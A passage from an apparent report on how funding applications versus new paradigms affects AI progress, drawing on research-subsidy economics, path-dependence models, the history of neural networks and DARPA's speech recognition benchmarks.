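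The effect of applications on AI progress also depends on who learns from them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a company that develops a large AI model and another that builds a product on it. The second company learns from experience, which makes it cheaper to adapt later versions of the same family of models. The quality of the underlying model is fixed by assumption, so work on the application doesn't improve it. Real developers do learn from their customers, but this case shows that experience can improve products without improving the underlying model.

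### Basic and applied research in French firms

*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019; final version 2021) estimates the newer model using data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. In the paper, basic research aims at general understanding "without specific applications in mind", while applied research aims to meet a specific, recognised need. One of its examples of a discovery with unplanned uses is the laser, which engineers later used in printers, fibre-optic cables, barcode scanners, eye surgery and DVD players.

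In their model, the economy has ten industries, and a firm may operate in several. A basic discovery always has a use in the industry where the firm was looking, and sometimes has additional uses in other industries. The firm can turn these additional uses into products only in industries where it already operates. A firm in three of the ten industries can therefore expect to develop three tenths of them, and other firms can develop the rest.

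A basic discovery also helps later applied research on the same product. For an average of about eight and a half years, each applied innovation that builds on the discovery raises productivity by 7.9%, compared with 5.0% for an ordinary applied innovation. So a government that funds basic research also gives companies a reason to do more applied research.

It is hard to observe ideas moving between industries, so Akcigit and colleagues infer these spillovers from firms' research spending. If basic research has unpredictable uses, firms with many lines of business should do more of it, and they do. Each additional industry is associated with a rise of about three percentage points in the ratio of basic to applied research, and that rise is about half the average ratio for a single-industry firm. To check whether firms good at basic research simply expand into more industries, the team used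 the French state's practice of merging unrelated companies into conglomerates, which had more to do with politics than with research. Firms in which the state had held a stake in the mid-1980s were still more diversified 20 years later, and the effect of diversification on basic research was larger when estimated this way.

The estimated model implies that firms fail to capture 68% of the cross-industry spillovers from their basic research, so they do too little of it. They also do too much applied research, partly because they spend money on taking customers from each other. The table compares the actual economy with three alternatives. In the last one, an imaginary planner sets all research directly.

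| | Workers doing research | Workers doing basic research | Growth per year | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy: 10% subsidy for all private research | 14.4% | 1.1% | 1.35% | – |
| Best single subsidy: 30% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 1.68% | 0.6% |
| Best separate subsidies: 49% basic, 11% applied | 16.5% | 5.6% | 1.71% | 2.8% |
| Planner | 16.9% | 6.7% | 1.88% | 4.6% |

The separate subsidies raise welfare, which Akcigit and colleagues measure as an equivalent rise in consumption, far more than a single large subsidy does, but they are hardly better for growth. The single subsidy achieves nearly the same growth by moving more people from ordinary production into research. The choice between the two policies would therefore matter little to someone who cares about the pace of progress and not its cost, but a lot to a funder with a fixed budget.

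This policy doesn't need a precise distinction between basic and applied research. Firms have an incentive to describe applied work as basic to get the higher subsidy. If a tenth of applied spending is mislabelled, the government can keep firms' average subsidy the same by lowering the official applied rate from 11% to about 7%. This correction works until about 23% of applied spending is mislabelled, when the official applied rate reaches zero. Beyond that, the policy becomes less accurate, but most of the welfare gain remains until about half is mislabelled. This is somewhat reassuring for funders of AI paradigms, who also have to work with an imprecise distinction.

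The claim that applied research stays in its own industry is weaker. Akcigit and colleagues first assume this and then test it. When they allow applied research to spill over, the model fits the data best if each applied innovation has between 0 and 0.02 additional uses in other industries, against about 0.12 for a basic one. But their industries are very broad. One covers professional, scientific and technical activities, and information technology firms dominate it. If a technique from translation software helped somebody build a coding assistant, it would probably not count as a cross-industry spillover. So we can learn little from the estimate about spillovers between AI applications, which may be much larger.

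The estimated spillover from basic research is also uncertain. When the team split industries into two groups, it estimated 0.33 additional uses in those that do the most basic research, including the one with the information technology firms, and 0.06 in the others. The economist Adhami warns that evidence on the size of knowledge spillovers is generally limited and relies on patents, which miss many innovations.

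### A break-even calculation

Applications can help general progress by teaching researchers something useful or by bringing in money. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented except where stated. Let general progress in a year, P, depend on method research, F, and on spending on compute for research and training, K:

P = F<sup>α</sup> × K<sup>β</sup>

where α and β measure how strongly progress responds to each. A dollar spent on methods raises F by one dollar. A dollar spent on an application raises F by s dollars, because some of the work is useful to everyone, and raises K by r dollars, because some of the revenue pays for compute. I.e. s is the spillover rate and r is the revenue rate. The dollar on the application does more for general progress if

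s + k × r > 1

Here k is the value of an extra dollar of compute relative to an extra dollar of method research. In this model, k = (β/α) × (F/K). If progress responds equally to both inputs and the field spends four times as much on compute as on methods, k is 1/4, because an extra dollar adds more when spent on the scarcer input.

Another way to estimate k is to ask how a sensible company would divide its budget between methods and compute. It would shift money between them until the last dollar spent on each brought it the same benefit. If it kept all the benefit of both, k would be 1. If rivals copied its methods and it kept only half the benefit of its method research, it would stop spending on methods while an extra dollar there was still worth two dollars of compute to the field, and k would be a half.

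The table gives the revenue rate at which the application breaks even, in dollars of additional compute spending per dollar spent on the application:

| Spillover rate, s | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 3.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The second row uses the top of the French range for applied research as a rough stand-in for s. The French figure counts additional uses in other industries, whereas s measures the share of each dollar of application work that also counts as method research. Building training tasks for a coding assistant could have a much higher s, because it is partly method research. If an application brings in no extra compute, s has to reach 1, meaning that each dollar spent on it must advance methods as much as a dollar of method research would.

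For most products, r is probably small. Suppose an application brings in $3 of lifetime sales for each dollar spent on it. The company pays 30% of its sales, or 90 cents, to the developer of the underlying model, and the developer spends 40% of that, or 36 cents, on compute for research and training. If half the sales would otherwise have gone to another product built on the same model, the additional compute is only 18 cents. With s at 0.02 and k at a half, a dollar spent on this application does about 11% as much for general progress as a dollar spent on methods. To do as much as spending on methods, the product would need about $33 of sales for every dollar spent on it.

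Investors can reverse this result. Suppose the same modest product leads them to expect much more revenue later, so they put five dollars into compute for every new dollar that reaches the developer. Then r is 2.25 instead of 0.18, and the application has the larger effect. A breakout product may therefore affect the pace of AI mainly by raising investors' expectations, and the actual sums matter a great deal (see "How far did ChatGPT move AI timelines?"). But serving customers also takes chips that the developer could have used for research, so a popular but unprofitable application could have a negative r.

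All of this applies only to small changes in spending, because k changes as spending grows. If successful applications pay for a lot of compute, compute becomes less scarce, k falls, and the case for the next application is weaker. Method research has diminishing returns too. On the French estimates, doubling spending on basic research produces only about 57% more basic innovations. The calculation also ignores timing and leaves out AI systems that do AI research, which could make s much larger.

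### When the same company does both

How well these models apply to AI depends on whether research on paradigms resembles basic research. It does in one important respect, because a new paradigm has uses in many industries. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) makes a similar distinction within AI, between applications that automate existing work, such as robotics, and deep learning, which could have a larger effect by serving as a general method of invention.

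But the official definition of basic research depends on the researchers' purpose, which is a poor guide to how widely people will use the result. The transformer came out of work on translation, so a survey could reasonably have counted it as applied research. Research at large companies has often mixed basic and applied aims. Bell Labs supported astrophysics because of its connection to microwave and satellite communication, and Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson won a Nobel Prize for work they did there. Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long molecules with no product in mind because it expected that any breakthrough in the field would probably be worth something to the company. His research led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues count such private research as basic.

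Much of what AI companies do may fit neither category. According to the federal science statistics centre's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, companies classified only 6% of their 2023 research and development spending as basic research and 15% as applied research. Most of the rest was development, which means using existing knowledge to make new or better products. Training a larger model with known methods could easily count as development, even though every application built on the model would benefit. The OECD has had to write separate guidance on which software and machine-learning projects count as research and development.

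Businesses also fund a larger share of basic research in the United States than they used to, up from 21% in 2012 to an estimated 35% in 2023, while the federal share fell from 52% to 41%, according to a report cited by AAU, an association of American research universities. This matters because the French result depends on firms being unable to use most of what they discover. The average firm in the data operated in about two of the ten industries. A company that sells access to one AI model in all ten could, in principle, profit from every use of a better method. It would then have much less reason to underspend on methods, and the case for a large subsidy would be weaker.

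Even a company that sells to every industry would lose some of the benefit of its methods if rivals copied them, so the case for subsidy depends heavily on secrecy. Akcigit and colleagues tested a version of their model in which others can build on only part of private basic research. The best subsidies stayed roughly the same as long as about 60% or more of that research spread, but were lower when less did. In the break-even calculation, a company that sells to every industry and keeps its methods secret captures nearly all of their benefit, so k is close to 1 and an application needs to bring in only about a dollar of compute per dollar spent. If the company publishes its methods or rivals can quickly work them out, k is lower, and outside money does more when spent on method research than on an application.

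## Do paradigms win on merit, or by being backed early?

Funding a new paradigm changes the pace of AI only if it affects whether or when the paradigm succeeds. If the best paradigm always wins as soon as computers are fast enough for it, early backers achieve very little. But if early support helps decide the winner, a small sum at the right time could affect the field for decades.

Forethought gives reasons to think both matter. Its case for backing paradigms rests on path dependence, meaning that early choices tend to shape which methods people develop later. A paradigm with good tools and impressive demonstrations attracts more people, who then make more tools. A funder could start this process by paying for the research itself, or for a test on which the preferred paradigm does well, such as a benchmark for honesty. But Forethought suspects that which paradigms win is partly inevitable.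 For this reason, and because competing with rich developers is expensive, it thinks the realistic opportunity is to give promising young paradigms a serious try, rather than to keep funding older ones that have had their chance.

This advice assumes that a good paradigm can fail because too few people backed it early. Two well-known models describe how that could happen, one about adopters and one about researchers.

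### How the worse option can win

The model of adopters comes from the economist Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, people one at a time replace an old technology with one of two new ones, each of which improves as more people use it. The two kinds of adopter have different natural preferences, and nobody can predict the order in which they will arrive.

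Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories are choosing between paradigms A and B. Half are language laboratories and half are robotics laboratories. Each earlier adopter of a paradigm makes it worth 2 points more to the next one, because there are more tools and trained people. If n<sub>A</sub> laboratories have already chosen A and n<sub>B</sub> have chosen B, the next laboratory gets:

| | From paradigm A | From paradigm B |
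|---|---|---|
| Language laboratory | 10 + 2n<sub>A</sub> | 5 + 2n<sub>B</sub> |
| Robotics laboratory | 2 + 2n<sub>A</sub> | 15 + 2n<sub>B</sub> |

B is the better choice for the field as a whole. Before anyone has adopted either paradigm, B is worth 10 points to the average laboratory and A only 6, and the benefit from earlier adopters is the same for both.

At first, language laboratories choose A and robotics laboratories choose B. If B gets three adopters ahead, language laboratories also do better with B, since 5 + 6 is more than 10, and everyone chooses B from then on. Likewise, if A gets seven ahead, robotics laboratories also do better with A, since 2 + 14 is more than 15, and everyone chooses A. Until A or B gets that far ahead, each new laboratory is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The chance that A gets seven ahead before it falls three behind is therefore 3/(3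 + 7), so the worse paradigm wins 30% of the time even though every laboratory makes the best choice available to it.

A funder has much more influence at the start of this process than at the end. If it pays for one extra laboratory to use B before anyone else has chosen, A's chance of winning falls from 30% to 20%. If it waits until A is seven ahead, persuading the next robotics laboratory to use B takes a subsidy of just over 1 point. After another 100 laboratories have joined A, it takes more than 201 points. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should back it at the outset. Later, small subsidies have no effect, while large ones may drive out the leading technology.

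In this example, the wrong choice sets the field back by a fixed amount, because both paradigms improve equally fast. The setback is greater if the losing paradigm would have improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, discuss such a case from Arthur's later 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves more with use and is better once more than 30 people have adopted it. People who consider only their immediate payoff all choose A. This case is more worrying for AI, because improvements that depend on scale can also look poor at first.

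Arthur suggests that something similar may have happened to steam cars. Petrol cars took a decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers switched to petrol and kept improving it. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam engine for cars need not weigh more than a petrol engine or use more expensive fuel. This is fairly weak evidence that the market chose wrongly, because a design on paper hasn't been tested by 70 years of everyday use, but it does suggest that petrol cars were later superior partly because manufacturers kept improving them after they took the lead.

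### Why a lead may not last

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with an option that people know to be worse. If option B would be better for everyone in the long run, someone could make money by getting it started. For example, the owner of B could pay the first users to adopt it and recover the cost from later ones. Adopters will also choose B from the beginning if they all know it will be better once it is popular and expect it to become popular.

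Their main example is home video. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format outsold it within months of arriving. VHS used a bigger cassette, so it could record for longer at the same picture quality, and customers cared more about recording time than about a compact cassette. Betamax lost its early lead even though people who wanted to swap or rent tapes had good reason to choose the more common format.

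This objection is weaker for AI paradigms than for video formats, because nobody owns deep learning and rivals can copy published methods. But Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish between a choice that people could have known was wrong and one that only turned out badly later. This distinction is a problem for the funder, because somebody choosing between paradigms in 1975 couldn't know how well each would eventually work. To do better than the field, a funder has to know something other people don't, or support several options and accept that most will fail.

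### When researchers give up too soon

The adopters in Arthur's model know what each option would give them today, but researchers often have to find this out by experiment. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Zollman models a group of researchers who each work on whichever method they currently think is better. The old method is well understood, and working on it reveals nothing about the new one.

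Zollman begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that really is better. Two of them think it probably is, so they test it, and both get disappointing results. A result of this kind has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts at 0.66, which is odds of about 1.94 to 1. Two bad results cut this to 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46. The table shows what happens to all four:

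| | Belief that the new treatment is better, at the start | After everyone shares results | If nobody shares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Researcher 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Researcher 3 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Researcher 4 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When they share results, all four fall below 0.5, so nobody tests the new treatment again and the group never discovers its mistake. If they don't share results, the fourth researcher keeps testing it and may get better results. The chance of two disappointing results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this would not take unusually bad luck.

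Zollman then ran computer simulations with groups of different sizes and shapes. Groups in which each researcher heard only from two neighbours found the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. This is a trade-off for the pace of progress, because slow communication protects a good idea from bad luck but also delays its adoption once the results are good.

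The effect holds only under narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a much wider range of assumptions, running each combination at least 10,000 times. In Zollman's simulations the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect. Rosenstock and colleagues found that less communication helped only when the methods were about this close, the group was small and each experiment gave little data. Otherwise it only slowed the group down. They also describe Zollman's finding that stubbornness can protect a good idea in the same way, because researchers with strong initial beliefs do not give up after a few bad results.

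Arthur's model fits AI only if a paradigm becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and Zollman's fits only if the choice between paradigms is so difficult that a few bad results could mislead the whole field. The history of neural networks is the best test of both models, because researchers abandoned neural networks twice before they became the dominant approach.

### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

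In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the history of neural networks, the systems behind deep learning, using 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of published papers. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify images. It got a lot of press, including a headline about whether it would replace human brains. The attention annoyed Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI at MIT, who also thought Rosenblatt's work lacked mathematical rigour.

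In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which included a proof of what these networks could not do. A basic perceptron in effect draws a straight line between two categories. It can't learn a rule such as "answer yes if exactly one of these two switches is on", because no single straight line separates the right cases from the wrong ones. The proof was correct, but a network with an extra layer between input and output can learn such rules. That layer was hard to train. Rosenblatt died in an accident two years after the book came out, so neural networks also lost their main advocate.

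Money made the imbalance worse. The US defence research agency now called DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and much of it went to Minsky. For the next three decades, leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a member of this circle, recalled that its leaders' students were "in" and others were out, and that its members helped the agency plan its next projects. This is close to Arthur's model, since the early winners had the money, the students and some influence over what the agency would fund next.

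Neural networks returned in 1986, when the psychologist David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation. It works backwards from the error in a network's answer to calculate how much each adjustable number contributed, so it can train the middle layers too. Koch and Peterson describe it as partly a rediscovery. If the main missing idea already existed, that supports the view that neglect held the field back. By 1989 Yann LeCun had built LeNet, a layered network that could read handwritten digits.

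Interest fell again in the late 1990s, this time for better reasons. Training a network took a lot of trial and error and wasn't guaranteed to find the best solution. It was also slow on ordinary processors, and special parallel chips cost too much. A rival method, the support vector machine, was about as accurate and had attractive mathematical guarantees. Koch and Peterson report that, with the computers and data of the time, all the main families of methods were reasonably competitive. Zollman's effect could occur in a situation like this, because researchers couldn't tell from small tests which method would be best in the long run. But there were far more researchers than in Zollman's groups, and a core of enthusiasts, including LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, carried on.

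Neural networks finally got help, mostly from outside AI research. Chip companies had developed graphics processors for video games and film effects. These processors do many simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors could greatly speed up training. Soon afterwards another team built ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures, by paying large numbers of people online to label them.

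In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the network AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly the same as LeNet's, but it had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with LeNet's three hidden layers and about 10,000. By then, people could see which method was ahead without a philosophical argument or a very careful experiment.

### Did neglect cost decades?

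Minsky and Papert's book probably didn't delay deep learning by the full 43 years between its publication and AlexNet. A rough calculation suggests that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s couldn't have done something like AlexNet even if they had tried. AlexNet took about six days to train on two graphics cards in 2012. If we assume that computing power for a given price doubles every two years, the same money would have bought 1/32 as much computing power in 2002, and the training would have taken about six months. In 1992 it would have taken about 17 years, and in 1986 about 135 years.

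A determined team could have bought more machines, or trained a smaller network on an easier problem. But the calculation ignores the large advantage of graphics processors over ordinary ones, so it makes training at the early dates look easier than it would have been. Even so, it suggests that a network like AlexNet was out of reach in the 1980s and early 1990s, but might have been possible some years before 2012 for a rich laboratory that believed in the idea. Labelling a million pictures would have been another obstacle, since researchers found this too expensive until they could hire workers online.

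The timeline also suggests a fairly short delay. Only five years passed between the 2007 demonstration with graphics processors and AlexNet, and ImageNet did not exist for the first part of that time. Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over because it benefited more than its rivals from large datasets and better computers, rather than because of a major intellectual advance.

In speech recognition, too, an unpopular method won soon after the technology was ready for it. Statistical models of speech had existed since the 1960s, but linguists derided them as "dumb engineering". In a DARPA contest in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and the following year the statistical approach won decisively. ("Can work on an application produce a new paradigm?" discusses these contests.) John Makhoul, a lead scientist on the winning team, thought the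 method had had a poor reputation largely because computers had been too weak and data too scarce.

The best reply is that computers and data depend partly on what researchers want. Perhaps suitable chips arrived late because few people asked for them. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) discusses the idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because chips made for another purpose happen to suit it. If neural networks had been fashionable in the 1980s, governments might have paid for the chips and labelled data on purpose. The money was there, as DARPA planned to put $1 billion into advanced computing for AI in that decade, in response to a Japanese programme. But specialised chips would still have depended on how many transistors manufacturers could fit on them. At the rate assumed above, a tenfold or hundredfold improvement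 from better design would have saved about 7 to 13 years, which is a lot, but only if somebody had made it early and kept it up.

To test whether neglect delayed neural networks, researchers could train them with today's know-how on data from 1995, using no more computing than a laboratory could afford then, and compare them with the support vector machines of the time. If the networks won easily, the field lacked knowledge that it could have gained sooner by trying harder. If they lost or drew, it mainly lacked hardware. Historians could also look at problems for which plenty of data existed early on, or at countries and companies that kept funding neural networks when few others did. If neglect was the main cause of the delay, those countries and companies should have been well ahead of everyone else.

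On the present evidence, neglect probably delayed progress by years rather than decades. Bringing a paradigm forward by five years would still be a major success for a funder, and the people who kept neural network research going through the second decline probably sped up progress. But this worked only because faster computers were on the way. The same funding would have achieved much less in 1975, however good the idea was.

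### Has research become narrower?

If early support matters most, a field that studies only one approach is taking a risk. To measure how concentrated AI research had become, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for terms related to five approaches. In the earlier years, different methods were popular at different times. In 2013, the year after AlexNet's victory, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply, while the numbers for the other methods stayed roughly level. Because the whole field was growing fast, the other methods' share of it shrank.

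The timing suggests that researchers were responding to a real advantage, but they may not have made every later choice on merit. Koch and Peterson point out that once a field judges papers by their test scores, the safest career choice is to improve the leading method slightly. Klinger and colleagues describe a similar process in which deep learning's success attracted investment in data and computing, which improved it further. Both accounts resemble Arthur's model after one side has pulled ahead.

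Klinger and colleagues got a less alarming result from a different measure. They used a statistical model to sort AI papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, into several hundred topics. Diversity of topics rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off on most of their measures from 2017 until the data ended in August 2020. In some of their checks it declined slightly, but AI research was still broader than before the deep learning boom.

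The two results are compatible because a topic is different from a paradigm. When researchers apply deep learning to medical scans, driving and translation, they make topics more diverse but not methods. Klinger and colleagues also found a relative decline in topics linked to symbolic AI and a slight decline in other statistical methods. Koch and Peterson's measure is more relevant to lock-in, although counting papers by keyword is crude and a paper on a hybrid system may mention several methods.

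Companies may have contributed to the narrowing. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company involvement covered a less diverse set of topics than the rest, and they averaged 26 citations against 14. Companies concentrated on topics such as recommendation systems, advertising and software for graphics processors, and did less work on health or the social effects of AI. But when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published, the gap in diversity between companies and universities was often too small to distinguish from chance. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, but so were MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

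A narrow field can also move faster. Koch and Peterson think that agreement on one approach and one measure of success largely explains why AI progressed so quickly after 2012. The drawback is harder to see, because it consists of methods that nobody developed. AlphaGo gives some idea of what could be lost, since it combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique for exploring possible moves. If everyone had stopped working on tree search when neural networks became popular, AlphaGo's developers would have had less search research to draw on.

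### Who pays for alternatives now?

Both studies end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and since then some large investors have backed alternatives. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It builds "world models", which learn to predict how a physical situation will develop instead of the next piece of text. Its funding is far more than supporters of neural networks had when money was scarce, but small compared with what the leading developers spend on large transformers.

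Established companies are trying other designs too. In May 2025 Google DeepMind showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that starts with random noise and refines a whole passage at once, instead of writing it from left to right. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, replace most of the transformer's attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text and so need less memory for long documents. These examples show that alternatives can get money, but companies rarely publish how they divide their research budgets, so we can't tell from them whether alternatives get enough.

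All three alternatives also use deep learning, and they can run on the chips and software that developers already have for transformers. In Arthur's model, they start with most of the benefits that the leader gained from its earlier adopters. The transformer had this advantage too, and it replaced the LSTM within a few years. A new design that reuses existing methods, chips and software therefore doesn't need much early protection. If it is clearly better, a developer with money will probably pick it up, and a donor's funding would bring it forward by only a short time.

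A paradigm that needs different chips, different data or differently trained people is in a much worse position, because it has to compete with decades of investment in established approaches. Its first results may look poor for reasons that have little to do with its potential. ARIA's programme to build AI with stronger safety guarantees is closer to this kind, because it depends on mathematical models of the world and on proofs that few AI developers now use. Early backing could make the most difference here, but judging by the history of neural networks, the wait for results could be long and depend partly on technology the funder doesn't control.

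## Can work on an application produce a new paradigm?

Work on a narrow language task has twice changed how people build AI in general, so a funder who wants a new paradigm doesn't necessarily have to pay for one directly. Work on speech recognition in the 1980s helped move the field from hand-written rules to learning from data, and work on machine translation in the 2010s produced the transformer. If these cases are typical, some of the credit that paradigms get for speeding up AI belongs to the applications they came from. But perhaps the same methods would have appeared at about the same time through work on something else.

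### How speech recognition lost its funding

In the 1950s many researchers expected the new science of linguistics to solve translation and speech recognition. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, became the best-known sceptic. His 1966 report for the National Academy of Sciences was polite but pessimistic about machine translation. In 1969 he published a much ruder letter about speech recognition, which Koch and Peterson quote at length. He wrote that speech recognition attracted funders in the same way as schemes for extracting gold from the sea.

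Furui (古井, 2015) summarises Pierce's argument in a Japanese retrospective that borrows the letter's title, *Whither Speech Recognition?* People hear surprisingly little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they already know. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English can't. Pierce inferred that no machine would recognise speech in general without something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that researchers kept building systems without learning anything definite from them.

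The letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for several years, until Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese company NTT, restarted it. Koch and Peterson think Pierce's criticism left little interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes one big exception. In 1971 DARPA began a speech programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, committing $3 million a year for five years. One resulting system, Harpy, may have met the programme's targets. But nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand, so people disputed the result, and DARPA ended the programme without paying for the planned second stage. IBM kept working on speech recognition anyway. Pierce made money scarce, but the dispute about testing seems to have hurt funding too.

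### One task, one score

Allen Sears, who managed DARPA's speech programme, had only a small budget in 1985. According to Koch and Peterson, he proposed a way to show immediately what the money was buying. Laboratories would compete to transcribe recordings they had not seen, and the most accurate would win the grant. Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, adopted the idea. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne's emphasis on evaluation with restarting the funding, and say that no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time.

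Researchers call this arrangement the common task framework. All competitors work on the same problem with the same training data. The organisers keep back a separate test set, so a system can't do well by memorising examples, and rank the systems by a single score. Everybody then has to disclose their methods. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Bill Highleyman had outlined many of these principles in 1959, in a thesis on handwritten characters. The idea was therefore almost 30 years old, but DARPA had the money and authority to make people use it.

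The first tests, in March 1987, used recordings of people reading sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The National Bureau of Standards chose 100 test sentences for each of two laboratories. Under the rules in Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, the laboratories could not tune their systems to the test recordings, and they had to report results both with and without a grammar, which limits the words that can follow one another. The test set was not fully hidden, because both laboratories had the text of every sentence in the collection and had sometimes fitted their grammars to it. The results without a grammar are therefore a fairer measure of how well a system recognized the spoken words.

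The system's output is scored by lining it up with the correct text. Suppose a speaker says "show all ships in the gulf" and the system writes "now show tall ships in gulf". It has inserted "now", substituted "tall" for "all" and deleted "the". It got four of the six words right, or 67%, but it made three errors, so its error rate is 50%. This score is crude because it ignores whether a mistake changes the meaning, but nobody has to argue about the result.

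Because participants had to disclose their methods, the benefit spread beyond the winner. The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which also moved quickly into products. Companies and universities from several countries joined the annual tests, some of them without DARPA contracts.

### Rules against statistics

The two laboratories in the 1987 tests took opposite approaches. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) entered ANGEL, a system that relied heavily on human knowledge of speech. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of that month's workshop, describes a pronunciation dictionary that CMU built with more than 150 hand-written rules. One rule allowed the "ee" sound in "Columbia" to shorten to a "y".

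The research company BBN entered a hidden Markov model. This treats speech as the output of a process that moves through a series of hidden states, which correspond roughly to parts of sounds. Training on recordings estimates how likely each state is to produce a given stretch of audio, and how likely one state is to follow another. The system then looks for the words with the highest probability given the sound:

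P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

As an invented example, suppose a recording fits "chips sail" slightly better than "ships sail", with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.18, but "ships sail" is 100 times more common in the training text. Multiplying each phrase's fit by its frequency makes "ships sail" 90 times more likely. This is a statistical version of what Pierce said people do on a noisy train, and it doesn't require any understanding of ships.

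Koch and Peterson report that BBN's system narrowly won in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and that the statistical approach won decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part. The 1987 result is weak evidence because the two systems were tested differently. BBN's system had trained on 600 sentences from each of the four speakers it transcribed, while ANGEL transcribed ten speakers without earlier samples of their speech. Each laboratory also tested its system on three visitors, but BBN's system first adapted to ten sentences from each of them.

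The 1988 result is more convincing. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* explains that the organisers gave both kinds of system the same 300 sentences, from 12 speakers, to allow direct comparison. By then CMU also had its own statistical system, Sphinx. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* says that the university had explored both approaches, and describes Sphinx as the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately from any speaker with a large vocabulary. Lee's *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (1990) reports word accuracy of 71% when any of 997 words could come next, and 94% with a grammar that left the equivalent of about 60 choices. So statistical models could also handle unfamiliar voices, the harder task that ANGEL had faced.

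The hidden Markov model dates from the 1960s and did not come out of DARPA's contests. The National Research Council notes that engineers and statisticians outside AI did much to bring it into speech recognition. James and Janet Baker took the method to CMU during DARPA's programme of the 1970s, because their university had neither speech experts nor enough computing power. They then joined IBM, where their program took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) credits Fred Jelinek's team at IBM with laying the foundations of modern speech recognition in the 1970s.

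Statistical speech recognition would probably have become generally accepted without the contests, because IBM was already committed to it and computers were getting faster. The contests may have sped up that acceptance by a few years, since a public result could persuade researchers who had dismissed the method.

### How the practice spread

The contests had a more lasting effect on how researchers choose between methods. From 1989 to 1992, DARPA ran workshops that brought speech researchers together with people who worked on written language. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023) says the workshops and the wider programme probably helped to push language processing towards methods based on large collections of text. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, goes further and says language technology was central to AI's move from human-written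 rules to machine learning. He thinks the research communities that formed around common tasks were critical to that move.

Ideas also moved between applications. From the late 1980s, members of IBM's speech team applied the formula above to translation, treating a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one. The team had also introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how hard a speech task was, and OpenAI now reports its pretraining progress in the logarithm of perplexity. Neither development would have been easy to predict from the market for dictation software.

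But other researchers were moving in the same direction. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how researchers in that field decided in the late 1980s that they needed to measure progress more rigorously. David Aha, a graduate student, made a collection of datasets available for anyone to download. Benchmarks would therefore probably have become common without DARPA, though perhaps later and with less funding.

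### Did AI advance because outsiders chose its tasks?

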